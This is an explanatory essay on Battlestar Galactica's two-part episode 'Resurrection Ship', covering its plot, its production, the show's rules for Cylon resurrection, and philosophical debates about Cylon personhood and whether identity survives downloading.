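# "Resurrection Ship" and the immortality of downloaded Cylon minds in Battlestar Galactica

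## What happens in "Resurrection Ship", and how do Cylons come back from death?

"Resurrection Ship" is a two-part episode of *Battlestar Galactica*, the science-fiction series that Ronald D. Moore developed for the Sci Fi Channel from an older show of the same name. The two parts aired on January 6 and 13, 2006, in the middle of the second season. In them, two human warships attack a vessel that gives the Cylons, humanity's enemies, new bodies when they die.

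The Cylons are machines that humans built and that rebelled. According to NYU Journalism's summary, the story opens forty years after the first war between the two sides, as Commander William Adama prepares his old warship, Galactica, to become a museum. By then some Cylons look exactly like people. These humanoid Cylons come in a handful of models, such as Number Six and Number Eight, and each model exists in many copies that look alike but lead separate lives. A Number Six, the lover of the scientist Gaius Baltar, sabotages the human defences, and the Cylons then destroy the Twelve Colonies with nuclear weapons. About fifty thousand people escape in a convoy of civilian ships guarded by Galactica. Laura Roslin, until then the secretary of education, becomes president, and Baltar later becomes her vice president. Months into the flight, the convoy meets a second, far more powerful warship,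 Pegasus, whose commander, Admiral Helena Cain, outranks Adama.

### The two episodes

Part I begins with the two warships about to fire on each other. Cain has sentenced two of Adama's men, Helo and Tyrol, to death because they accidentally killed a Pegasus officer while stopping him from raping a Cylon prisoner. The prisoner is a Number Eight whom the crew later nickname Athena. Adama sends fighters to get his men back and Cain sends hers to meet them, but neither will order them to fire. The standoff ends when the pilot Kara "Starbuck" Thrace returns from a reconnaissance flight with photographs of an unknown ship in the Cylon fleet that has been following them. Naked, inactive bodies are visible through the ship's windows, and several have the same blonde woman's face.

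Roslin brokers a truce under which the two commanders will attack the Cylon fleet together and settle the fate of Helo and Tyrol afterwards. She doesn't expect it to last. In private, she tells Adama that Cain will attack him at the first chance and that he has to kill her first. Adama is appalled and answers that he is not an assassin.

Baltar learns what the strange ship does from a Number Six known as Gina, whom Cain is holding in a cell on Pegasus. Gina had served aboard as a spy, and the crew have tortured and raped her. In the dialogue recorded in Battlestar Wiki's *Resurrection Ship, Part I*, she tells Baltar that she had expected to be killed by the humans once her mission was over, and to wake in a new body. They kept her alive instead, and now she wants to die. Baltar points out that she can't, because her mind would only move to another body. The Federalist's *Revisiting Battlestar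 Galactica Resurrection Ship Parts 1 and 2* (2018) gives her reply as "Not if you destroy that ship."

Baltar tells Adama and Cain that a Cylon agent who dies in the human fleet is too far from the Cylon homeworld for her mind to return there, so the Cylons have a ship following the humans to receive the minds of their dead. Cain immediately sees that without the ship, any Cylon who dies this far from home will stay dead, and that Cylons who know this may take fewer risks. She also hopes they might give up the chase altogether.

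Adama comes to share Roslin's view. Cain's second-in-command, Jack Fisk, reveals over drinks that Pegasus once had a civilian convoy. Cain stripped those ships for parts, took the people she could use, had the families of those who resisted shot, and left the rest in space. Part I ends by cutting between two sets of orders. Adama tells Starbuck to shoot Cain in the head after the battle, on hearing the word "Downfall". Cain tells Fisk to kill Adama and his officers on hearing the words "Case Orange". Each is counting on the other's crew to be celebrating and off guard.

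On the eve of the battle, Adama asks Athena why the Cylons hate humans so much. She reminds him that he said in a speech just before the Cylon attack that humanity had never asked itself why it deserved to survive, and adds, "Maybe you don't."

In the attack, civilian ships lure away the Raiders, the Cylon fighters. Adama's son Lee, call sign Apollo, flies a small stealth craft in close and disables the resurrection ship's faster-than-light drive with a missile so that it can't jump away. Starbuck had ruled out a nuclear warhead because the Cylons would have detected its radiation. The resurrection ship has no weapons, and the human fighters destroy it by firing through its windows. The two human warships fire on the basestars, the large Cylon warships that guard it. One blows up on screen, and the fate of the other is unclear. Lee collides with a wrecked craft, ejects, and watches the battle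 while his suit leaks air. A rescue crew revives him, and he later admits to Starbuck that he hadn't wanted to come back alive.

Adama then calls Starbuck and, instead of giving the code word, tells her, "It's not enough to survive. One has to be worthy of surviving." Cain calls Fisk and doesn't give her order either. In the commentary transcribed in Battlestar Wiki's *"Resurrection Ship, Part II" Podcast*, Moore explains that Adama had to back down first so that the audience would fear Cain was still going to kill him. Moore thinks Cain's retreat shows a woman in touch with morality who has done horrific things.

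Cain dies anyway. Gina senses that the ship has been destroyed, kills her guard with Baltar's help, and asks him to shoot her, since "suicide is a sin". He refuses, tells her that she needs justice, and lets her keep the guard's gun. She waits for Cain in the admiral's quarters, shoots her, and escapes from Pegasus. Gina, who revealed the ship so that she could die permanently, is still alive at the end of the story, but she can no longer come back from death.

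### How the writers arrived at the ship

Until this episode, Cylon rebirth happened out of sight. The idea of giving it a location came up in the writers' room, and Moore believes he wasn't there at the time, according to his commentary in Battlestar Wiki's *"Resurrection Ship, Part I" Podcast*. The writers reasoned that if the pursuing Cylons could fight without caring whether they died, the machinery that resurrected them had to be travelling with them, and would make a very tempting target. They first planned to use the ship in a story called "The Raid", in which the humans would get inside a Cylon base and find clues to the ship's location. That story didn't work out, but the writers kept the ship as the target Cain would destroy at any cost.

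"Resurrection Ship" was also meant to be a single episode. The first cut ran about twenty minutes too long, roughly two acts, and Moore felt that removing that much would eviscerate it. The paired assassination orders fell at the end of the second act and made a natural cliffhanger, so the producers split the story there. Neither half filled its slot, so they could shoot more material, including Starbuck's flight past the resurrection ship, which had happened off screen in the first version.

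### Downloading, step by step

When a Number Six dies within reach of the resurrection ship, her consciousness and memories leave her body as some kind of signal. No episode explains how, and Battlestar Wiki's *Resurrection*, which gathers the rules from across the series, offers only the guess that it is a form of wireless. A receiving station picks up the signal and loads it into a spare body of the same model, which has had no consciousness until then and lies in a tank of thick, opaque fluid. These stations are on the Cylon homeworld, on other planets, aboard the resurrection ships, and at the Resurrection Hub, the central installation that controls them all.

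"Downloaded", an episode from later in the second season, shows Cylons waking after death. It opens on the day of the attack on the Colonies, with the Number Six who had sabotaged the defences, later known as Caprica Six. A nuclear shockwave kills her, and she wakes in a tank with a Three, a Five, a Six and an Eight standing around her. According to Fandom's *Downloaded*, their job is to calm the newly reborn. The scene then repeats with Boomer, a Number Eight who had served as a pilot on Galactica without knowing she was a Cylon. She had shot and wounded Adama, and a member of his crew had then shot her dead. Boomer wakes, sees another Eight with her own face looking down at her, and starts screaming.

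Both women remember their former lives, including how they died. The human resistance on the occupied planet Caprica uses this against the Cylons. Its fighters switch from attacking patrols to bombing a café, hoping that Cylons who remember the pain of an explosion will abandon their settlement. Downloading can also hurt. Cavil, a copy of Number One, complains of severe headaches after one rebirth and compares the next to a white-hot poker in the skull. Cylons of the same model can access each other's stored memories, but do not receive them automatically. In the fourth season, an Eight chooses to take in the memories that Athena left behind when she downloaded.

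Resurrection is militarily useful because a Cylon can make suicide attacks, escape a prison or a crippling wound by dying, and bring home whatever she has learned. Gina had been counting on escaping this way, but her captors prevented it.

### The limits

The attack exploits the limited range of downloading. If a Cylon dies too far from a station, her mind may be lost for good. Baltar says the Cylons built the resurrection ships to extend the normal range, so Battlestar Wiki treats them as boosters for the Hub.

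A dying Cylon within range of a resurrection ship also downloads whether she wants to or not, which is why Gina needs the ship destroyed before she can die permanently. Battlestar Wiki also claims that the Cylons who run a ship can't turn anyone away. Its evidence is the third-season episode "Rapture", in which Athena, whom the Cylons consider a traitor, downloads to a resurrection ship to rescue her child and nobody stops her. This is weaker evidence than Gina's case, since the Cylons may have chosen to let Athena in.

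Cylons can certainly act against a copy once she has downloaded, by "boxing" her, which means storing her mind without a body for an indefinite time. They can do this straight after the download, while she is still lying in the tank and can't resist. The stored minds go to the Hub. Cylons box copies whose memories they consider corrupt. In "Downloaded" both heroines are in danger of being boxed, because their sympathy for humans threatens a society that would rather not think about the genocide it committed. Battlestar Wiki calls boxing the Cylon equivalent of capital punishment and records only one case of a whole model being boxed, the Number Threes. Boxing is reversible, however, and in the fourth season the Cylons give a boxed Three a body again.

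Resurrection also has a practical limit, because stations seem to take the dead in turn, so a large number of deaths creates a queue. After the café bomb, Caprica Six kills a Number Three who was about to shoot a resistance fighter, and works out that the Three won't be back to report her for at least 36 hours.

### Where the technology came from

The series did not explain the origin of downloading until "No Exit", in February 2009. In that episode Sam Anders, a former resistance leader with a bullet in his brain, recovers memories of a much earlier life. Resurrection goes back some three thousand years, to humanoid Cylons on the planet Kobol. Their descendants settled on a world called Earth, learned to have children, and let the technology lapse. About a thousand years later, five researchers there redeveloped it under the name "organic memory transfer". When nuclear war destroyed their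 world, all five died and woke up aboard a ship they had placed nearby.

They set out to warn the Twelve Colonies against making the same mistakes with their own machines. Because they travelled below the speed of light, they arrived some two thousand years later, though only a few years had passed on board. The first Cylon war was already under way, and the Colonies' robot soldiers were trying and failing to create living bodies. The five offered to give the machines humanoid Cylons with the power of resurrection if they stopped the war, and the machines accepted. Cavil, the first of the new models, later turned on the five, killed them, blocked their memories and planted them among the humans. Two of them, Tyrol, who is in the cell on Pegasus, and Saul Tigh, Adama's second-in-command, appear in "Resurrection Ship" without knowing that they are Cylons.

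### Where the rules slip

Boomer's death is hard to reconcile with Gina's plan, which depends on distance mattering for resurrection. Boomer dies on Galactica with no Cylon ship in sight, and "Downloaded" cuts straight to her waking. Brad Ideas' *Do Cylons have an FTL radio?* adds the case of a copy of the model Leoben, who also dies among the humans and comes back.

A follow-up post, Brad Ideas' *On 33, and FTL Radio in Battlestar Galactica*, lists possible explanations for how a dead Cylon's mind reaches a new body. A hidden relay in the human fleet may store minds until the next encounter with the Cylons, but that fits badly with how quickly Boomer wakes. Cylons may have a limited-range faster-than-light transmitter in their heads. Or a ship may have been trailing the humans all along, just outside sensor range. "Resurrection Ship" more or less adopts this last explanation, which works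 for Boomer if a mind can travel farther than the range of Galactica's sensors.

The problem returns in the third-season episode "A Measure of Salvation". The humans hold Cylon prisoners who carry a deadly virus, and plan to kill them near a resurrection ship so that the infection will download along with their minds. Helo thwarts the plan by killing the prisoners before Galactica jumps. The critic at Jammer's Reviews asks why Galactica had to go anywhere if Boomer's mind could get home from where she was. One reader replies under the review that the crew didn't know where the nearest ship was and wanted to be certain. That is a fair defence of the plan, but Helo's sabotage only works if no resurrection ship was within reach when the prisoners died, and the viewer has to take that on trust.

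Jammer's Reviews also asks how a Cylon can download after an explosion has destroyed the brain that held her memories, and where those memories stay until someone retrieves them. The 36-hour queue makes the storage problem worse, since dozens of minds must be waiting somewhere without bodies. The review advises accepting the ship as a wildly implausible device and moving on to the moral questions. Even if the distances don't add up, the show keeps the basic rule that a Cylon out of reach of any station dies for good. The fourth-season episode "Faith" relies on this rule for the death of an Eight. Slant Magazine's *BSG Saturdays Season 4 Ep 6 Faith* describes her looking past the people around her towards whatever comes next.

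### What the victory changed

Cain had predicted that mortal Cylons would be more careful and might stop coming. The first prediction comes true in "Scar", three episodes after the battle. The humans spend a month mining ore in an asteroid field, which TV Obsessive considers possible only because the resurrection ship is gone. The Cylons send just a few Raiders to harass them. One Raider, which the pilots call Scar, keeps killing them.

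Athena explains to Starbuck that Raiders also come back from death. In a speech quoted by a reviewer on IMDb, she says that human pilots take months to train and their skills are lost when they die, while for a Raider death is "a learning experience". The Raider called Scar has died and learned many times. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Scar*, it will now do anything to survive because its next death will be permanent. The loss of the resurrection ship has left the Cylons fewer and more cautious, and has made Scar harder to kill. Scar ambushes from behind and uses another Raider as a decoy. Starbuck flies straight at it, nearly throwing her own life away, then breaks off and leads it into the sights of a fellow pilot, who destroys it.

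The second prediction failed. The Cylons had other resurrection ships and brought one forward by the end of the second season. In the third season, they guarded these ships with more basestars than before. Resurrection stopped only in the fourth season, when the humans and a faction of rebel Cylons destroyed the Hub.

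## Does the series treat Cylons as conscious persons?

Gina, the prisoner who told Baltar about the resurrection ship, had once been Admiral Cain's lover. The television film *Razor* (2007) shows how she was imprisoned. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Gina Inviere*, she came to Pegasus as a civilian systems analyst, and she and Cain were discreet about their relationship but didn't hide it. After the attack on the Colonies, she helped Cylon soldiers board the ship. When an officer exposed her, Gina killed two marines but hesitated to shoot Cain, and the officer knocked her unconscious. Cain told Lieutenant Thorne to interrogate her using degradation, fear and shame, and to be as creative as he needed to be. The interrogation produced no information. Thorne whipped her, and he and other crewmen raped her, until she barely reacted to anything.

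Thorne, the officer whom Helo and Tyrol later kill, calls his prisoner "it". In the dialogue from "Pegasus" on IMDb, he warns Baltar to keep his distance because "it killed seven of my crew". With Baltar is a Number Six whom only he can see or hear. When she sees the woman shackled to the floor, she cries, "My God, Gaius, it's me!"

Colonel Fisk still holds Thorne's view of Cylons after Thorne's death. In Part II of "Resurrection Ship", two Pegasus crewmen start beating Helo and Tyrol in their cell, and Fisk throws them out. Helo protests that Thorne was trying to rape a prisoner. Fisk answers, "You can't rape a machine, Lieutenant." In commentary transcribed by Battlestar Wiki, Moore says the line makes viewers question their own view, since the prisoner "looks, walks, talks, smells, seems to be a person" but is a machine. Billie Doux, the critic at Doux Reviews, calls Fisk's reasoning faulty.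 The crew were using rape as torture, which would be pointless if she were only a machine.

In Part I, after Cain's visit to the cell turns violent, Gina springs at Baltar, then sinks to the floor and asks him to kill her. In Battlestar Wiki's transcript, Moore says she is the face of a people who committed a genocide larger than any in human history, and he wonders whether viewers still hate her at that moment or feel for her. He says he doesn't mind which, but both reactions assume that she is a conscious person.

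The people who made the episode also assumed that Cylons are conscious persons. When Baltar brings Gina clothes, he turns his back while she dresses. In the version they shot, the invisible Six took hold of his head and made him look at what the Pegasus crew had done to Gina. The director, Michael Rymer, cut Six from the scene because she distracted from the two people in it. An early draft also had Gina kissing Baltar while he held her. Tricia Helfer, who plays every Number Six, objected that a woman who had survived gang rape and torture wouldn't want anyone to touch her. Moore agreed at once, and the kiss was changed to a touch of the hand. Battlestar Wiki notes that Helfer had read about post-traumatic stress for the part. In the next episode, "Epiphanies", Gina bites Baltar when he tries to kiss her. Years later, in Uproxx's *Tricia Helfer talks the lasting impact of 'Battlestar Galactica'*,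 Helfer said that viewers, some of them from the military, had told her that Gina's story helped them through a difficult time.

### Adama changes his mind about one Cylon

Athena's treatment on Galactica changes more slowly. In the original one-hour cut, nobody mentioned that Thorne had tried to rape her. Moore thought this was wrong, and when the episode became two episodes, he added a sickbay scene in which Adama apologises to her and says it was his fault because he was in charge. Jacob Clifton, who reviewed the series for Television Without Pity, noticed that Adama now calls Athena "she" and "her", where he used to call her "it".

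Adama had already been inconsistent about Cylons. Strange Horizons points out that earlier that season, in "The Farm", he dismisses the idea that Boomer was just a machine. Soon afterwards he meets Athena, who has Boomer's face, and tries to strangle her.

Moore explained where this was heading in *Battlestar Galactica Interview*, which the law professors Solove, Hoffman and Desai conducted shortly before the fourth season began in 2008. The story skips a year between the second and third seasons. During that year, Moore said, Adama often visited Athena's cell because he had time on his hands. He talked and listened to her, found himself confessing things, and at some point stopped thinking of her as a machine. Moore admitted that it was "a bit of a cheat" to let most of this happen off screen. The series therefore gives viewers very little reason for Adama's change of mind beyond long acquaintance.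 Moore also thought that Adama, if asked, would call Athena an exception. Accepting all Cylons as people would force him to question how the humans were fighting the war and whether their cause was righteous.

### Five conditions for being a person

In *And They Have A Plan*, a chapter in the essay collection *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008), Robert Arp and Tracie Mahaffey ask whether anyone can blame the Cylons for killing billions of people, given that Cylons are programmed machines. They answer that we can if Cylons are persons, meaning beings with rights and responsibilities. A person in this sense need not be human. Societies have at times refused to count women, children and slaves as persons, and intelligent aliens might qualify if we ever met any.

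They set five conditions, and a Cylon has to meet all of them:

1. A person can reason. When the Cylons occupy New Caprica, a planet the humans have settled, Cavil argues that public executions will frighten the humans, and that frightened humans won't resist.
2. A person has mental states, such as beliefs, desires, emotions and self-awareness. One of the examples is Gina. Cylons can tolerate a great deal of pain, so her wish to die shows how much she is suffering.
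3. A person uses language, which involves more than passing on information as bees do when they dance. The lawyer Romo Lampkin tells Caprica Six about a woman he lost and asks whether her love for Baltar hurts as much. "Yes," she says. Roslin, listening from another room, feels that part of her world has just fallen down.
4. A person can have relationships with other persons. Athena marries Helo and risks her life for Hera, their daughter.
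5. A person is morally responsible, as a free being who could have acted otherwise. Here the evidence is what the Cylons did: they killed billions, took away the New Capricans' freedom, and used women as incubators against their will.

The examples for the first four conditions are good, but the list of crimes doesn't show that the Cylons could have acted otherwise. Arp and Mahaffey come close to this problem when they quote Athena telling Adama that she has no hidden programs waiting to be activated and makes her own choices. They use her speech as evidence that she can express beliefs, "leaving aside" whether she has free will, and never return to that question. Instead they conclude that beings capable of such complex relationships with persons must answer for how they treat those persons. The argument is also circular, because they try to find out whether Cylons are responsible by asking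 whether they are persons, after already making responsibility part of what a person is.

When Boomer shot Adama, she was carrying out a mission that others had planted in her without her knowledge. If all Cylons were like that, it would make more sense to blame whoever programmed them than to blame the Cylons themselves.

The series contains better evidence of Cylon freedom than the chapter uses. Athena is the same model as Boomer, but she turns against the Cylons and stays loyal to Adama. Moore told Solove and colleagues that the Cylon models at first agreed on everything, but by the time of New Caprica they were arguing openly. The Sixes and Eights wanted a different relationship with the humans and won over a majority. Later the Threes began making decisions without consulting anyone. If copies of one design can end up on opposite sides, the design alone doesn't determine what they do.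 Perhaps design and experience together determine it, but one can say the same about people.

### What Cain could still say

Arp and Mahaffey's case that Cylons have mental states has a different weakness. They accept that a computer could work through Cavil's argument without being a person, so they require feelings as well. But their evidence for feelings is again behaviour, such as Gina's plea or the look of ecstasy on a Number Three's face.

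The first words spoken in the series are a Number Six's "Are you alive?", followed by "Prove it." Nathaniel Hanks, in *They Have a Plan*, connects them with the problem of other minds, which is that nobody can observe another being's experience directly. He also brings in the philosopher David Chalmers's idea of a zombie, a creature that acts exactly like a human, down to writing about consciousness, but experiences nothing. Leoben raises a similar doubt while Starbuck is torturing him. When she says a smart Cylon would switch off its pain software about now, he replies that he might, and she wouldn't even know.

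Cain has a particular reason to distrust Cylon behaviour because Gina was her lover while working for the Cylons. Cylon agents need to pass as human, so even one that felt nothing would have reason to plead and cry convincingly.

Cain could even answer Doux that torture might work on a machine that only imitated fear, if the imitation was good enough to make it talk. That could explain an interrogation, but it hardly explains what Cain ordered. She had just learned that her lover, Gina, had betrayed her, and much of what she did to Gina looks like revenge. It is difficult to see what she would gain from humiliating something she truly believed could not feel humiliated.

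The stronger argument against Cain is that Cylon bodies are like human ones. Hanks quotes a line from the series saying that Cylons have the same internal organs as humans, and under the article he adds that they have brains and nervous systems. People think animals are conscious mainly for these reasons, and Hanks considers Cylons conscious "by any reasonable definition". Someone could doubt that a desktop computer feels pain because it is built nothing like an animal, but Cain can't give that reason for doubting Gina's pain, since Gina's body is similar enough to a human's that she passed as human on Pegasus.

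A determined sceptic can still say that a zombie would have a nervous system too. Hanks gives the philosopher Paul Churchland's reply that being able to imagine a zombie doesn't make one possible. If similar bodies and similar behaviour aren't evidence of consciousness, Cain has no good grounds for thinking Fisk is conscious either. She could reply that Fisk was born and Gina was manufactured, but she would then need to explain why that affects whether Gina can feel.

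### Seeing it from the Cylons' side

The writers had first raised this question in the first-season episode "Flesh and Bone". Leoben claims to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the fleet, and Adama sends Starbuck to interrogate him, reminding her that Leoben is a machine. Moore told Solove and colleagues that he wanted to know whether a human being could watch someone scream and bleed and still think of him as "just a really good simulacrum", which Starbuck is unable to do in the episode.

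The Sci Fi Channel's executives also seem to have had trouble seeing Leoben as just a machine. David Eick, who ran the series with Moore, recalled that this episode caused their worst disagreement with the network, which found early drafts of the torture too extreme. The producers asked why the network was objecting when Leoben wasn't a person. They wanted the audience to have the same trouble. The dispute shows how hard it is to suppress the reaction to Leoben as a person, but a perfect simulation of a person would provoke it just as reliably.

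"Downloaded" shows viewers the inside of Caprica Six's mind, which Starbuck and Cain never see. After she wakes in her new body, she starts seeing and talking to Baltar, who she has been told is dead and whom nobody else can see. According to Fandom, she keeps him secret, along with her feelings for the real Baltar. Until then Baltar had been the character with an invisible companion, and viewers took those scenes as a look inside his head, so they now get the same look inside hers. She also has no human in the room to deceive, and she hides her feelings rather than displaying them. Den of Geek's *Battlestar Galactica season 2 episode 18 review* found that the episode's Cylons had the same doubts and frailties the series had been showing in its humans.

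Sharing a Cylon's point of view through the camera nearly settles for viewers whether Cylons are conscious, because a philosophical zombie, which has no experiences, would have no point of view to share. Cain, as a character in the story, doesn't have this evidence.

The makers' own account fits this. Moore told the law professors that in the opening miniseries the Cylons were a faceless enemy, mostly off screen, with a few hints of something more. As the series went on, the writers began to treat them as "human in all but name", with a culture only about forty years old and their own ideas of truth and justice. He added that Cylons say they have souls, and asked, "Can we say they don't?" Eick wanted viewers to be able to sympathise with the Cylons' point of view and even find it justifiable. The Cylons believe that humanity has had its turn. He compared this to *Planet of the Apes*, with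 the humans as the less evolved species that refuses to go away.

### Why aren't the Cylons cleverer?

In 2008, some of the philosophers writing about the series expected to meet something like Cylons within decades. Arp and Mahaffey cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast that robots would surpass human intellect by 2050, and they thought machines that behave much like Athena and Caprica Six would probably follow "in the not-so-distant future". In the same book, Jerold Abrams's chapter *Embracing the "Children of Humanity"* adds forecasts by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected that people would be able to copy their minds into machines by about the late 2030s, and that the artificial intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of his day. Abrams borrows Moravec's name for such machines, "mind children", and urges people to treat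 them as children, because the Colonies treated theirs as slaves and they revolted. As of December 2026, AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, but nobody has copied a human mind into a machine.

Abrams finds the Cylons disappointing by the standard of those forecasts. Humans can do only so much to improve the brains they are born with, whereas Cylons are artificial and could presumably keep upgrading theirs. Yet they seem content to be about as intelligent as people, which Abrams calls "a miss in the plot". To the defence that Cylons want to be more human, he replies that trying to overcome one's limits is a large part of being human. He also rejects the idea that they need human-level intelligence to learn how to love. They believe in a God who loves everyone and knows everything, so they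 can hardly think that greater intelligence prevents love.

The later episode "No Exit" partly answers the complaint. In it, Cavil rages at his makers for giving him a body so much like a human's, with eyes that can't see gamma rays. So at least one Cylon wants to be more than human. But he is talking mainly about his senses, and Abrams could still ask why no Cylon has done anything about these limits.

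Human-sized minds make the Cylons easy to recognise as persons. Arp and Mahaffey's examples all work because Gina pleads and Caprica Six loves in ways that humans know from their own lives. Abrams's partial exception, the Hybrid, is much harder to judge. She lies in a tank at the centre of a Cylon warship, which she controls and which serves as her body. She is aware of everything on board and talks constantly, mixing technical readings with wild poetry. A Six tells Baltar that most Cylons think the Hybrid has gone mad and that her words mean nothing, while the Leobens believe that God speaks through her. Abrams doubts that she is self-conscious in any way that humans or Cylons would recognise. The other Cylons have never found out whether she is trying to tell them something, but they give her no vote and expect her to obey.

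## Is the Cylon who wakes up the one who died, and is endless life good for her?

In Part I of "Resurrection Ship", President Roslin, who has cancer, jokes that Adama might get her a new body, "one of those young Cylon models". She assumes that a woman who woke in that body with Roslin's mind would be Roslin. Cylons assume the same whenever they download. If they are wrong, the Caprica Six who woke in the tank was a new woman with a dead woman's memories, and she felt remorse for an attack on the Colonies that someone else had helped carry out.

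### Memory or body

The question concerns numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual. Gina and Caprica Six look exactly alike, but they are two different women. In *I'm Sharon, But I'm A Different Sharon*, a chapter of *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy*, the philosopher Amy Kind sets out two accounts of what makes someone the same person over time.

The psychological account goes back to John Locke, who held in the seventeenth century that a person's identity reaches as far back as her consciousness does. His readers usually take this to mean remembering an experience from the inside. Only Colonel Tigh can remember the horror of losing his eye in a Cylon prison this way, whereas anyone can learn the first line of the Colonies' scriptures. For Locke, anyone who remembers your experience from the inside is you. Kind imagines Adama and a worker from the fleet's fuel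 refinery exchanging all their memories overnight. On Locke's view, the worker then wakes in Adama's body, and Adama wakes in the worker's. Later versions of the account add intentions, preferences and character to memory.

On the bodily account, which Kind associates with the philosopher Bernard Williams, a person lasts as long as her body does. Adama spent more than a week in a coma after Boomer shot him. Everyone still took the man in the infirmary for Adama, though nothing in his mind connected him with the commander who had reached out to shake her hand. Williams also doubted that minds could swap bodies, because a personality depends on the face and voice that express it. Kind asks readers to imagine Baltar's stammering excuses in Adama's gruff voice. That objection doesn't apply to Cylons, who get the same face and voice back. But the new body in the tank is not the one that died,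 so on this account nobody survives a download.

Kind concludes that resurrection makes sense only on the psychological account, citing the Cylons' confidence. A human facing brain surgery that would transform her personality might wonder whether the patient who woke up would be her, but Cylons don't have this worry about resurrection. On New Caprica, Starbuck kills her jailer Leoben five times, and after the fifth he still taunts her that he'll see her soon. Athena talks Helo into shooting her so that she can wake among the Cylons and rescue their daughter. When an Eight returns to Galactica with the child, nobody asks which Eight she is.

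This is good evidence of what the Cylons believe and of how the writers want viewers to take the story, but poor evidence that the Cylons are right. Suppose that downloading killed Athena and produced a perfect duplicate. The duplicate would remember Helo raising the gun, remember expecting to wake up, and conclude that the plan had worked. Any earlier Leoben who had been wrong about surviving would be dead and unable to report the mistake. Kind also argues that the bodily account is incompatible with resurrection, but it is incompatible only with the Cylons' own description of resurrection, which is in doubt.

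### Two women who earned the same wings

Boomer and Athena make trouble for the psychological account as well. Kind's argument runs as follows:

1. After waking on Caprica, Boomer remembers earning her pilot's wings. If remembering an experience from the inside makes you the person who had it, Boomer is the pilot who earned them.
2. Athena, in a cell on Galactica, has the same memory. By the same rule, she is also that pilot.
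3. Identity is transitive: if A is B, and B is C, then A is C. So Boomer must be Athena.
4. Boomer is not Athena.

The last step needs little defense. Athena and Boomer don't know each other's thoughts, and in "Rapture" Athena dies to rescue the baby while Boomer threatens to snap its neck. When Lee Adama puts a gun to Athena's head over Boomer's shooting of his father, she insists, "It wasn't me," and she doesn't remember the shooting. Yet she tells Tyrol, Boomer's former lover, that they haven't met but she remembers him, and she describes herself to Adama as Sharon, "but I'm a different Sharon".

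A defender of Locke might reply that Athena doesn't really remember earning the wings, since she got the memory from someone else. But Boomer's present brain also received the memory by transmission, because the body that sat in the cockpit died on Galactica. If getting a memory from outside disqualifies Athena, it is hard to see why it doesn't disqualify Boomer. On the bodily account, the pilot is dead and two other women remember her life, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

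Kind prefers to amend the psychological account rather than give it up. She draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person can have what matters in survival even if nobody in the future is identical to her. Kind imagines that the Cylons valued Caprica Six so highly that they downloaded her into two bodies at once. Both women wake up remembering that she found Baltar in bed with someone else, and both feel betrayed. They are two people, so they can't both be Caprica Six, and neither has the better claim. Strictly speaking, then, Caprica Six no longer exists. But if only one download had taken place, everyone would say that she had survived. Parfit denies that a second success could turn the first into a death, since "Two does not equal zero." On this view, a dying Cylon should care whether someone will carry on her memories, intentions and character,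 and here two people will.

Survival of this kind comes in degrees. If each download after the fifth lost a little more of a Cylon's memory, there might be no fact about whether she still existed after the twelfth. Kind also suggests that if Boomer died out of range, part of her would live on in Athena. Parfit found such thoughts consoling, and said his life no longer seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. Boomer might find them less consoling, since Athena shoots her dead in the finale, long after Cylons have lost the power to download.

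### Copying or moving

Walker (2011) introduces the debate in *Personal Identity and Uploading* with Parfit's best-known example, a machine called the Teletransporter. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in the traveller's body, destroying the body in the process. It sends the record by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an identical body from new matter. In a second version, an improved scanner leaves the original unharmed. The traveller steps out of the booth, complains that the machine isn't working, and learns that his duplicate is on Mars. He would be unlikely to let someone shoot him just because the duplicate would live on. If the man on Mars is only a copy in the second version, it is unclear why destroying the original would make him more than a copy in the first.

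Athena shows that the Cylons can do something like the second version, because she is on Caprica with many of Boomer's memories while Boomer is alive and flying from Galactica. Abrams infers that the Cylons had somehow "backed up" Boomer's mind into other Eights. Battlestar Wiki's *The Hub* suggests that Boomer, as a sleeper agent, couldn't refuse other Cylons access to her memories, or that she had died and downloaded before the series began. Either way, two living women shared those memories. Another Eight later takes in Athena's memories and can massage Helo's back in a way that Athena, his wife, learned only after meeting him. Athena still has those memories too.

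So the Cylons can copy memories, and the simplest explanation of a download is that it copies the rest of the mind as well. Another possibility is that memory is copied while consciousness moves. Caprica Six tells Baltar that both will go to a new body. The Eight with Athena's memories knows that she isn't Athena, which fits this second explanation. So does a vision in the third season, when D'Anna, a Number Three, sees five robed figures after a bullet has killed her and before she wakes in the tank, as if she were still having experiences with no working body. But she can report the vision only afterwards, and her new brain might have produced it as she woke.

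Parfit replies that the difference between copying and moving matters much less than people think. The woman in the tank lacks only the old body, and she has every psychological link to the dead woman that the dead woman would have had to her earlier self if she had lived to the next morning. Even so, Parfit admitted he still had some doubt that he would survive the Teletransporter.

Walker is more confident. He defends the possibility of surviving as an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer, assuming that computers can be conscious and that a scan can capture everything important. Most of the students and friends he asked would not step into the Teletransporter to avoid a three-week trip by spaceship. He then asked people to imagine that a stroke tonight will destroy many of their memories and much of their intelligence. Aliens can make a healthy replica of them, but only the original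 or the replica may go on living. Most people chose the replica. Walker argues that if they would still choose it for purely selfish reasons, they must believe that they would survive as the replica.

He also imagines scientists discovering that aliens have been replacing everyone's body each night during sleep. He thinks hardly anyone would conclude that she was born that morning and that her children were someone else's. He is probably right, but this reaction has the same weakness as the Cylons' confidence, because people would feel this way whether or not they had survived the night.

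To deal with multiple copies, Walker compares a person to a play. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play still exists in every printed copy. Philosophers call each copy a token and the play itself a type. In Walker's view, the bodily account is right about the token, which dies with the body, and the psychological account is right about the type, which continues in any number of replicas. A type here is much narrower than a Cylon model. Gina and Caprica Six are both Sixes, but their different memories make them different types. The distinction accounts for the two Caprica Sixes, who would be two tokens of one type. It is less helpful to someone about to die, because she has experiences to lose and a manuscript doesn't. She wants to know whether she will feel anything after the shot, and the survival of her type doesn't settle that.

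Walker grants that losing the token is a real loss, but one a person might reasonably accept in return for something better. Most Cylons don't face that choice. Caprica Six lost nothing by downloading, whoever woke up, because the shockwave had already killed her. But Athena was healthy when she had herself shot, so if downloading only makes duplicates, she unknowingly gave her life for her daughter.

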